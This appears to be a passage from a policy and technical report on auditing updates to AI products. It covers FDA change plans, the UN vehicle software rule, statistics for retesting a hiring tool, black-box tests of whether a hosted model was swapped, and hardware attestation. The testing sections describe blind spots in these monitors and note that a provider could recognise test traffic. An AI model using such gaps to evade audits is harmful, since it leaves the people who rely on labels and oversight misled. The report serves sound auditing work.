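The maker of a medical device sold in the United States normally has to return to the FDA before making a significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for future changes along with the original product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance that the agency first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

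- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact, including their benefits and risks.

According to the National Law Review, approving the plan can authorise the device and its future modifications together. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists changes a plan may include, such as accepting images from new scanners, retraining the model, changing its architecture, and slightly adjusting the intended use.

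One example is Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024. It runs in the cloud, so hospitals depend on the maker to run the right version, much as users of a hosted language model do. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second AI model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information is missing, version 2 uses version 1 alone.

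Under the plan, version 2, like version 1, had to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it (its specificity). The maker also had to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study. Of the 83 who had the disease, version 2 identified 37 and version 1 identified 34. Of the other 217, version 2 cleared 191 and version 1 cleared 188.

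These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the test was meant to rule out a serious decline, and it did. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve, employs some of the researchers and keeps the full details of the new model secret. That makes the FDA's advance approval of the test more important, because it prevented the company from choosing a convenient pass mark after seeing the results.

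A margin of 10 points is wide for a device that finds only about four in ten cases. If each version only had to stay within 10 points of the previous one, a few updates could make the device useless even though each update passed. The fixed minimum of 30% prevents this, and any change plan for a frequently updated AI system should include a fixed minimum.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but each test gives the maker some information about which versions do well on those patients. By the fiftieth version, the maker might be selecting models that happen to suit those 300 people. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance calls for sequestered test data, which is kept apart from development.

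An update that departs from the plan is subject to the ordinary rules and may need a new submission. If the maker releases the update without a required submission, the FDA can treat the device as illegally marketed, send a warning letter, and seek a recall or seizure.

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a change plan, and 15 of those were in radiology. The final guidance appeared only that December, so the share may have risen since. To write a plan, a maker must know in advance what it will want to change, which is easier for a scanner program than for a product built on a language model that another company is still developing.

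### Auditing the update process: UN Regulation 156

Before selling a car in Europe, a manufacturer must have an authority approve the vehicle type, including systems such as its brakes and steering. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to those systems. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to new vehicles generally since July 2024.

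The manufacturer must first show that it has a sound process for managing updates. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits that process and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine and record which vehicles will receive it, whether it is compatible with their other software, whether it affects any approved system, and whether it adds functions that were absent when the authority approved the vehicle. The manufacturer can release an update without asking the authority first, unless the update affects an approved characteristic. In that case, it must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require new tests.

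The regulation ties approved software to the vehicle type with an identifier called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so software relevant to steering, which falls under Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer assigns a new identifier when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. For each identifier, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions it covers and data, such as hashes, for checking their integrity. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard socket in the car. If the car does not store it, the manufacturer must tell the authority which software versions correspond to it.

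The identifier on its own is weak evidence, because the manufacturer assigns it and the car's own electronics report it. The register makes it much more useful, because an authority with doubts can remove a control unit from a car, hash its software, and compare the result with the manufacturer's records. A language model's host could easily copy the numbering system, but nobody outside could obtain the running model to check it in the same way.

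If the manufacturer wrongly decides that an update is minor, vehicles on the road may no longer match their approval. The authority can withdraw the approval or the certificate for the update process. In the EU, authorities can also order a recall, and the Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. The manufacturer can identify the vehicles to fix from its records of which ones received the update.

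| | EU AI Act | FDA change plan | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a change is minor | The provider, or the notified body if it issued a certificate | The FDA approves kinds of change in advance; the maker decides whether an update fits | The manufacturer, through a process that an authority has audited |
| What the company records | Planned changes, in its technical documentation | The plan, and the test results for each change | Each update, the vehicles that received it, and software versions tied to an identifier |
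| After a wrong decision | New assessment, correction or withdrawal, fines | New submission, warning letter, recall or seizure | Loss of approval, recall, fines |

In all three systems, the company usually makes the first decision about an update. The FDA limits that discretion most, because the maker must commit to a test before it knows the result. This makes the FDA's approach the best of the three on the quality question. The vehicle rules handle the identity question best, since they require a record of exactly which software the approval covers. An AI Act provider could combine the two by writing a test protocol into its technical documentation and keeping a register of hashes. The definition of substantial modification does not require either in that much detail.

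### A hiring tool on another company's model

Suppose a small company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Besides completing the self-assessment that the AI Act requires, it has paid an independent laboratory for a voluntary certificate stating that the tool wrongly screens out fewer than 1% of applicants who meet every stated requirement for a job. The tool sends each application to a language model hosted by another company, which later moves its customers to a newer version of the model. Some applicants who would have got an interview under the old version no longer do, although neither the tool's maker nor the employers who use it have changed anything.

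If a host changes the model under a hiring tool in a way that the tool's maker did not plan for and that affects the tool's accuracy, the change fits the definition of a substantial modification. It is less clear who counts as having modified the tool. The AI Act treats a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as the system's new provider, which on a literal reading could make the host responsible for a hiring tool it does not know about. It is more sensible to say that the host changed only its own model, since the tool's maker chose to build on a component that someone else can change, but CERRE leaves open how changes to a model relate to the duties attached to products built on it.

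The host has no conformity assessment of its own to repeat, and the rules for general-purpose models treat modifications differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a company that modifies a model may become its provider if the modification substantially changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small loss of accuracy in ranking shop assistants would hardly count as such a change.

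The host may not have to tell the tool's maker about the new version. CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies in the supply chain should notify each other of modifications.

Many hosts let customers choose a dated version of a model instead of a general name that always leads to the newest one. The maker should use a dated version, which would have prevented Tuesday's surprise. But the date usually identifies only the weights, so it would not have protected customers from the routing and compiler faults at Anthropic in 2025. Hosts also retire old versions, so using one only postpones the problem. A version that never changes also keeps its security weaknesses after people discover them.

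Advance notice gives the maker time to test a new version before its customers depend on it. For that to work, the new version must be available during the notice period, and the old one must keep running until the tests are finished. If the new version fails, the maker also needs time to adjust its prompt or find another supplier. Sixty days might be enough for a new test but leaves little time to change suppliers and complete a reassessment. Notice doesn't help with accidental changes or changes the host considers too small to mention.

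The written agreement that the AI Act requires between the maker and its supplier should define "change" to cover precision, filters, routing and serving software as well as weights. The maker should also ask for a dated log of changes, a guaranteed period for each version, and access for its assessor. CERRE points out that the rule on component suppliers lacks the exemption that exists elsewhere for hosts that forbid high-risk uses, which leaves the position of such a host uncertain.

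A small software company has little power to negotiate with a leading AI developer and may have to accept the standard terms. Even a good contract mainly compensates the company afterwards if someone notices a breach, and it gives nothing to an applicant who missed out on an interview.

The maker can rerun the laboratory's test whenever the model changes. Of these remedies, only retesting produces new evidence on whether the tool still meets the requirement, and it doesn't depend on the host's opinion of which changes are minor. How much testing is needed is a statistical question.

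### How much retesting is enough

The certificate says that the tool wrongly screens out fewer than 1% of qualified applicants. The laboratory can test this by drawing 299 applications at random from qualified people and giving the tool a pass only if it wrongly rejects none of them. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 299 correct results in a row would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, or just under 5%.

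If a system passes all 299 tests, the laboratory can say, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below 1%. It needs 299 tests because a system with a 1% failure rate would have a just over 5% chance of passing 298.

The tests have to be independent. If the laboratory makes ten slightly different copies of each of 30 real applications, it learns much less than it would from 300 independent ones. The result is also an average over all applicants. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority, only about 15 of the 299 tests concern that group, and 15 correct results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%. To show a rate below 1% for the minority as well, the laboratory needs 299 tests on that group alone.

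Now suppose that the model changes every week and the maker repeats the 299 tests on each new version. Take the bad case in which all 52 versions in a year sit exactly at the 1% limit, so that none of them deserves to pass. Each has a 4.95% chance of passing anyway. The chance that all 52 fail, as they should, is 0.9505⁵² ≈ 0.07, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)⁵² ≈ 0.93, or about 93%.

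On average, two or three of the 52 would pass. A 95% confidence level applies to one test of one version, so a company that tests every week has 52 chances a year to pass by luck.

The 93% figure is the chance of at least one wrong pass during the year if all 52 versions are at the limit, not the share of certified tools that are bad. If only five versions were at the limit, the chance would be about 22%. Versions well over the limit are much easier to catch. If all 52 had a failure rate of 2%, the chance of any passing would be about 12%. Weekly retesting with 299 applications is therefore a fairly good defence against a large decline but a poor one against versions only just unacceptable.

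The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts on a single version. A maker that tests a version at the 1% limit on 14 fresh samples has about an even chance of passing at least once. The certificate should therefore require the maker to report every run, including failures.

Good versions will also sometimes fail the test. A tool with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials. It would fail the test about 13 times a year, and its maker would soon be tempted to ignore the result or run the test again.

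The laboratory can reduce the risk of a wrong pass by running more tests on each version. For that risk to fall to 5% over the whole year, each version at the limit must have less than about a 0.1% chance of passing, which takes 689 tests without a failure. But half of the good versions would then fail, so it is better to use an even larger sample and allow a few failures.

| Rule for each weekly version | Chance that at least one of 52 versions at the 1% limit passes | Chance that a version with a 0.1% failure rate fails | Tests per year |
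|---|---|---|---|
| 299 tests, no failures | 93% | 26% | 15,548 |
| 689 tests, no failures | 5% | 50% | 35,828 |
| 1,310 tests, at most 3 failures | 5% | 4% | 68,120 |

Running 1,310 applications through a language model costs little, but someone has to judge the results. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 437 hours, or eleven people working full-time every week, which few small software companies could afford.

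A reviewer can save work by giving the old and new versions the same applications and judging only the cases where their decisions differ. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on 10 of 300 patients. At that rate, a reviewer would judge about 44 cases each week instead of 1,310, and those 44 would take about 15 hours. This method reuses the same applications, so the maker may gradually fit the tool to them. The test set is also hard to keep secret from the company hosting the model, because it receives every test application. Replacing part of the set each week would limit both problems at a moderate cost.

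Another language model could do the judging. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such AI judges. The paper argues that an update needs separate clinical evaluation if a judge helped to select it. The same caution makes sense in hiring. If the maker used an AI judge to choose the new prompt, a good score from that judge is weak evidence that the prompt is better for applicants.

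Releasing fewer versions would be more practical for most makers. With a fixed version of the model and four planned updates a year, even the simple rule of 299 tests gives only an 18% chance of at least one wrong pass when all four versions are at the limit. Four rounds of 1,310 tests would cost about a thirteenth as much as weekly rounds. Makers could release urgent security fixes between rounds if the certificate allows it and they test the fixes soon afterwards.

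Another approach is statistical and spreads the permitted risk of error over a series of decisions. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops guarantees for an AI analyst that judges one study after another while its decision procedure changes. The analyst can hand a study to a human expert instead of deciding. A retesting scheme could similarly add a third outcome to pass and fail, sending a borderline version to the laboratory for a larger test before any applicant encounters it.

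These calculations assume that the maker knows when a new version arrives. If the host makes unannounced changes between test rounds, the results apply only to the version that was tested, and the maker needs a way to detect the change.

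## Testing from outside whether the served model has changed

The maker of the hiring tool cannot see into its host's data centre, but it can send the model questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. Differences are hard to interpret because language models normally choose words partly at random, so even an unchanged model seldom gives the same long answer twice. Statisticians have standard tests for whether two sets of results come from the same source, and researchers have adapted several of them to hosted models.

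### The identity question as a statistical test

The null hypothesis is that the served model is the one the assessor tested. The assessor collects answers from the served model and rejects this hypothesis if an unchanged model would be very unlikely to give them. A false alarm is a rejection when the model has not changed, and the test's power is its chance of detecting a change that has happened. A test that never rejects the hypothesis has no false alarms but also no power, so both figures are needed to judge a test.

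Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the host then replaces it with a model that always says "yes". The assessor asks the question ten times and raises an alarm if all ten answers agree. An unchanged model would trigger this alarm about 0.2% of the time, and the new model would trigger it every time. If the new model instead said "yes" 60% of the time, the assessor would need to ask about 200 times for an 80% chance of detecting the change, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of queries needed depends mostly on how much the change shifts the answers, so assessors can use fewer queries if they find questions whose answers shift a lot.

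The assessor needs to send more requests if the provider replaces the model for only some of them. If one request in ten goes to another model, 29 requests give a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. But the assessor also has to recognise the other model's answers. If only three in ten of those answers are recognisably different, the assessor needs about 100 requests for the same chance of detecting the replacement.

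Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, built this kind of planning into a test called IRIS. It asks a model for random numbers, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. A small pilot on known models shows how many queries a chosen error rate requires, and the auditor fixes that number before contacting the endpoint under suspicion. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model.)

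Repeated testing produces more false alarms, as with weekly quality tests. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 alarms a year on a model that never changed.

### An authentic copy or the model's earlier answers

An assessor can check whether an endpoint is serving the model it advertises by comparing its answers with those of an authentic copy of the model. This is straightforward when the developer has published the weights, because the assessor can run its own copy.

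When another company resells a closed model, testers can compare the reseller's endpoint with the developer's official API instead of a copy of the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. About 46% of the endpoints in the study failed a fingerprint test, and one that claimed to serve GPT-5 looked like a much smaller Chinese model. But the official API only shows what the developer is serving today. If the developer replaced the model last week, an honest reseller's endpoint would still match the official API, and the comparison would miss the change.

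Alternatively, an assessor can compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones. This is the only comparison an outsider can make when a developer serves its own closed model. It can detect a change since the first set of answers, but it can't show that the model was genuine when the assessor collected them.

That weakness matters less for a label than for a customer who suspects fraud. A label covers what the assessor tested on certain dates, so answers from those dates are the right reference. The assessor should collect them during the quality tests, using both an ordinary customer account and any special account the provider has set up. If the answers from the two accounts differ statistically, the assessor has not been testing the product that customers get.

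### Why honest variation defeats the earlier tests

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that much later work builds on. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to both the endpoint and the reference, and collects around ten answers per prompt from each. The test lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they have the same character. If answers from the same source match each other more than answers from different sources do, by more than chance would explain, the two sources probably differ.

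In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's open-weight Llama models and flagged 11 of them. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

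*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes only one answer per question from the endpoint. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same question on a local copy of the model, scores these and the endpoint's answer by how unlikely their words are under that copy, and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100. If the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks over many questions should be spread evenly. Ranks that bunch together indicate that the endpoint differs from the local copy. The test uses ordinary user questions and usually detected more than Model Equality Testing did, though neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models. The new test works only if the auditor has the weights.

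Both tests were designed to compare an endpoint with one reference set-up, or very few, but honest providers serve the same model in many ways. For example, they choose different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it picks less likely tokens more often. Providers may also penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt.

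Trivial differences can cause alarms too. Model Equality Testing flagged one company's endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

An auditor can prevent these false alarms by raising the threshold until no honest settings cross it, but this makes the test less able to detect real changes. Suppose honest settings shift the average answer by up to 3 units on some scale, and switching completely to a cheaper model shifts it by 8. The auditor can still detect the complete switch. But a provider that uses the cheaper model for 10% of requests shifts the average by only 0.8, well within the range that honest settings produce.

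Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measured how much statistical power both earlier tests lose when their thresholds are set to tolerate a realistic range of honest set-ups. With 200 requests, neither test had any power against 10% substitution. They were promoting a rival method and had adapted the older ones, giving Model Equality Testing only two answers per question. But a separate check with ten answers per question also found zero power, even at 25% substitution.

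The older test, Model Equality Testing, was already weak against partial substitution without this extra allowance. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), when a provider answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which was its false-alarm rate.

### API-TAIL: counting the answers that don't fit

API-TAIL tests for partial substitution by counting very untypical answers rather than relying on the average. Legitimate settings make all of an endpoint's answers slightly more or less typical of the model, whereas partial substitution adds a few that are very untypical. The method therefore removes the general shift before counting.

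The auditor first runs its own copy of the claimed model over each answer. The copy gives the probability of every token, and the surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a predictable word has a low surprisal and an unexpected one a high surprisal. The score for the whole answer is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The expected surprisal and the standard deviation come from the copy's probabilities at each point in the answer. If the expected total is 40 and the standard deviation is 5, an answer with a total surprisal of 58 has a z of 3.6.

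The next step is temperature alignment. If a provider runs the model at a higher temperature, every answer looks surprising and all the scores rise together. The auditor therefore recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to nearly zero.

The auditor then counts the answers with a z-score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one answer in 740 would exceed 3, so 200 answers from an unchanged model would usually contain none. Real scores fit a normal distribution less closely, because a repetition penalty or a system prompt affects answers in ways that a change in temperature does not.

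The auditor therefore sets the threshold for the count by experiment. It runs its copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary settings such as temperature, penalties and numerical precision, and simulates honest audits of each. For each configuration it finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed, and it uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the main experiments the thresholds were between 5 and 8 odd answers out of 200.

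Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classified as honest, serving either Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba or Gemma-4-31B-it from Google. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of them. If the range of configurations had not included the penalties, the audit would have flagged Alibaba's own Qwen endpoint 27% of the time. The researchers relied on the providers' documentation and a short technical check to decide which endpoints were honest, so they could also have overlooked a substitution that API-TAIL missed.

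To measure statistical power, they mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the claimed model. The table gives some results for 10% substitution and 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and fixed settings, and long answers had up to 400 tokens and the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
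| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | A cheaper model from the same family | 89% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and answer type, and the median across all 16 was 99%. But as the second row shows, with long answers API-TAIL caught the previous Qwen release from the developer's platform at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. The same release from another provider was much easier to catch, presumably because the two companies serve it differently. An auditor who knows only the median could badly overestimate the chance of catching a particular substitute.

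An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. But it requires the weights of the claimed model, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. The developer could use it to check the cloud companies that resell its model, and so could an assessor whom the developer allows to score answers on its premises.

Even then, the assessor would need to build the list of legitimate configurations from the label's entry on permitted changes. The list Mei and colleagues used includes 4-bit copies for Qwen, and their audit flagged three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 0.3% of trials. The parcel assistant's label does not permit quantisation, but this version of API-TAIL would probably let a quantised copy pass.

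### Border Input Tracking: comparing a model with its past

For closed models, the most promising test is Black-Box Border Input Tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It needs neither the weights nor log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that log-probabilities can reveal a single step of extra training from one token of output, but many APIs don't supply log-probabilities.

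The new method looks for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. The researchers call these border inputs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Send the model many very short prompts, each three times, at the lowest temperature the API allows. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and record how often each token appears.
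3. Later, send the same five prompts three times each, again at the lowest temperature.
4. Compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones. If prompts that used to produce two different tokens now always produce the same one, the model has probably changed.

Trying each candidate three times misses some good prompts, because a perfectly balanced prompt gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. More tries would catch more of these prompts but waste money on the majority of candidates, which are not border inputs.

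The later check needs several prompts because, by the same arithmetic, one balanced prompt will seem to have settled on a single token in a quarter of all checks, even if nothing has changed. All five will do so together only about once in 1,000 checks.

The lowest temperature helps because of how models turn scores into probabilities. Suppose a model gives its two leading tokens scores that differ by *d*, and that no other token has a realistic chance. At temperature *T*, the probability of the leading token is

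1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

Now suppose a tiny change to the weights increases *d* by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tied prompt: *d* goes from 0 to 0.01 | Prompt with a clear favourite: *d* goes from 1 to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | Above 99.9% both times |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50% → above 99.9% | 100% both times |

At an ordinary temperature, the change is nearly undetectable on either prompt. As the temperature falls, the output on the tied prompt increasingly favors one of the tied options, while the output on the other prompt stops responding to small changes in the model. For very small changes, halving the temperature cuts the number of queries needed on a tied prompt to about a quarter. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity grows without limit on border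 inputs, such as the tied prompt, and vanishes on all others.

Exact ties between scores are common in practice, though they should be extremely rare because the scores could take almost any value. The researchers attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations in how servers process each request.

Laboratory tests of Border Input Tracking used nine small open-weight models, with changes of various sizes. Accuracy was how often a method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 50% is guessing. Border Input Tracking reached 90% at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. For the same money, the best rival that needed only text, a low-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, reached 61%. That rival needed $67 a year to reach 88%, hence the paper's reported 30-fold saving. When the change was a single step of extra training, Border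 Input Tracking still scored 87%.

In the trial on 131 commercial endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input on 102 of them, or 78%. They had chosen cheap endpoints, with an average price of no more than 50 cents per million tokens, so the trial provides little evidence about the most expensive models.

Two of the 29 failures were endpoints that hide the model's reasoning. The method needs the first token the model generates, which on those endpoints is part of the hidden reasoning. This could be a serious obstacle for labels, because many leading models reason before they answer and don't show customers the raw reasoning. Some APIs let the user switch reasoning off, but the assessor would then be monitoring the model in a mode that customers may not use.

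In most of the other failures, the search found no ties. It found none for DeepSeek V3.2 on DeepSeek's own service, although it found some for the same model at several other hosts. In an earlier search, the researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none on Amazon's service after nearly 15,000 requests. An assessor therefore has to try each service before promising to monitor it this way.

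The researchers also checked 53 endpoints from that earlier search once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one, in which Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model. Two more may be connected with a similar redirection. Nobody has confirmed the other five, and the number of changes the test missed is unknown. The researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, so they would not have counted a fault like Grok's 16 hours of antisemitic posts.

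When an endpoint has no border inputs, an assessor can use a broader and more expensive test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a fixed set of prompts every few hours, 800 requests in all, and compares the answers with a baseline. It combines evidence across rounds using a statistical method designed for repeated checking, which keeps frequent testing from producing many false alarms. In trials on a locally hosted model, it detected switches to a new model, a new version, 8-bit weights and different serving software, each at the next round.

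| Test | Compares the endpoint with | Can an outsider use it on a developer's own closed model? | Requests to the endpoint per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | An authentic copy or earlier answers | Yes, with earlier answers | About 250 |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | An authentic copy | No | 100 |
| API-TAIL | An authentic copy | No | 200 |
| Border Input Tracking | Earlier answers | Yes, if it has border inputs | 15 |
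| Stability Monitor | Earlier answers | Yes | 800 |

### Harmless alarms and missed changes

A sensitive test also detects changes that customers would not care about. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and found a difference in 14 of them. They attribute these differences to quantisation and to variations in low-level software. A label that expired at every such difference would rarely last long enough to be useful.

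The way an assessor asks questions can cause a false alarm even when the model hasn't changed. A model answers the same question differently late in a long conversation than in a fresh one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared reference answers from fresh conversations with the same models' answers after a long exchange. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged all nine models in most of its runs. Asked for a random digit, one model answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A ranking test had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% when the reference answers came from the official API and followed exactly the same conversation. For a label, the simplest precaution is to start every check in a fresh conversation with the same settings as the baseline.

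The size of a difference in outputs is also a poor guide to its importance, because two versions can word their answers quite differently and still be equally accurate. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

These tests can miss changes that matter. Stability Monitor took 18 rounds to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. Border Input Tracking uses tiny prompts on unrelated subjects, so it would probably miss a filter or hidden limit that affects only one kind of request, such as the limit Anthropic placed on help with AI development. It would also miss a new system prompt in the parcel assistant if the laboratory sent its test prompts straight to the language model's host. Customers reach the assistant through a web chat with no temperature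 setting, so the laboratory would need to check that part of the product separately.

A pass in Model Equality Testing covers only the sampled answers, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating it as a certificate that the provider serves the right model. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could also recognise test traffic and treat it differently. Tests that rely on answers alone cannot fully rule this out. Evidence signed by the chip that runs the model would depend less on how the provider treats the assessor's questions.

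### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but it seldom shows what. Leshin and colleagues note that earlier safety tests may no longer apply after a silent change. An alarm should therefore lead to a new quality test, and the result should determine whether the label is withdrawn.

Suppose the laboratory that tested the parcel assistant gets an alarm on 12 November. It should repeat the check the same day with new requests, preferably from another account. If each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, both checks would give false alarms in about one in a million pairs.

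If the second check also finds a change, the laboratory should note on the label's status page that it detected a change on 12 November and that the October results may no longer apply. It should ask both the software company and the model's host what they changed. Either may not know, so the laboratory shouldn't wait for a reply before it starts testing.

The refund tests are the best place to start because they cover the most costly mistake. The laboratory can also repeat all 1,000 attempts quickly, since a computer can check whether the assistant paid out. The 3,000 questions on delivery and refund rules take longer because someone has to judge any answer that differs from October's in more than wording.

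| What the laboratory finds | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| The repeat check finds no change | The label stays valid, and the laboratory records the alarm |
| A company explains the change, the label permits it, and the assistant passes again | The label stays valid, with a new test date and a new baseline |
| The assistant passes again, but the change is unexplained or not permitted | The old label ends; the laboratory may issue a new one with a short expiry date that describes the model version as unconfirmed |
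| The assistant fails | The laboratory suspends the label until the company fixes the fault and passes a new test |
| The laboratory cannot finish the tests within ten working days | The laboratory suspends the label until it has the results |

For this scheme to work, the label should permit new hardware and serving software, provided the assistant passes the tests again. Otherwise, replacing a chip would invalidate the label even if every answer remained correct.

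The assessor can reasonably leave the label in place with a warning when the worst likely loss is a €50 refund. But a hiring tool can reject hundreds of applicants in ten days, and most of them would never find out that its label was under review. For a product like this, the assessor should suspend the label as soon as the second check confirms the change.

A long period without alarms should not extend a label's expiry date, because the tests can miss narrow changes and people can find new ways to trick even an unchanged assistant.

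## Using secure hardware to tie a test result to the running model

An assessor who can only query a hosted model has to trust that the provider answers those queries the same way it answers everyone else's. Some chips can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded, and researchers have proposed using these statements to link an assessor's test result to the model that customers use.

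### Hardware attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer chip designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes their successors, confidential virtual machines, which run ordinary software. The protected area can now also extend to some NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models.

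Hardware attestation is the signed statement of what the chip has loaded. Suppose the company hosting the parcel assistant's language model wants to show which model it is running:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine containing the server software, which is the program that runs the model.
2. The chip computes a hash of this software as it loads. Engineers call the hash a measurement.
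3. The server software loads the weights, hashes them and adds that hash to the statement.
4. The chip signs the statement with a secret key tied to the hardware. The statement includes a random number that the person checking has just sent.
5. The person checking examines the statement.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks for the last step. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificates. The measurement must match a reference value, which is the hash of the approved software. The random number must be the one just sent, so that the host cannot replay an old statement.

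The chip measures only the server software, which then measures the weights. The hash of the weights is therefore only as reliable as that software, so someone outside the host has to be able to read its code. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash for every answer. This avoids rehashing a huge file each time, but it relies on the TEE to stop anyone from changing the weights in memory afterwards.

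Providers also have reason to want this technology, because it can let them run a model in someone else's data centre without letting the operator copy it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a set-up in which the weights arrive encrypted and a separate service releases the key only after the attestation has passed.

### What the hash of a secret file proves

Anyone can work out the reference value for public software by building the program and hashing it. But only the developer can compute the hash of secret weights, so everyone else has to accept the value the developer gives them. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that an outsider then learns only that "something with this digest [hash] is running inside the TEE".

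Suppose the host announces that the parcel assistant's model has a hash beginning 7f3a, and every attestation that week contains the same value. The software company can conclude that the file did not change during the week. It cannot tell whether this is the file the laboratory tested in October, or whether the model gives refunds to anyone who asks twice. A bad model's hash would be just as stable, so attestation alone is evidence of the model's identity but not its quality. To tie a test result to the running model, someone has to record the hash of the weights during testing, which the October laboratory couldn't do because it never had access to the file.

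### Running the test inside the protected area

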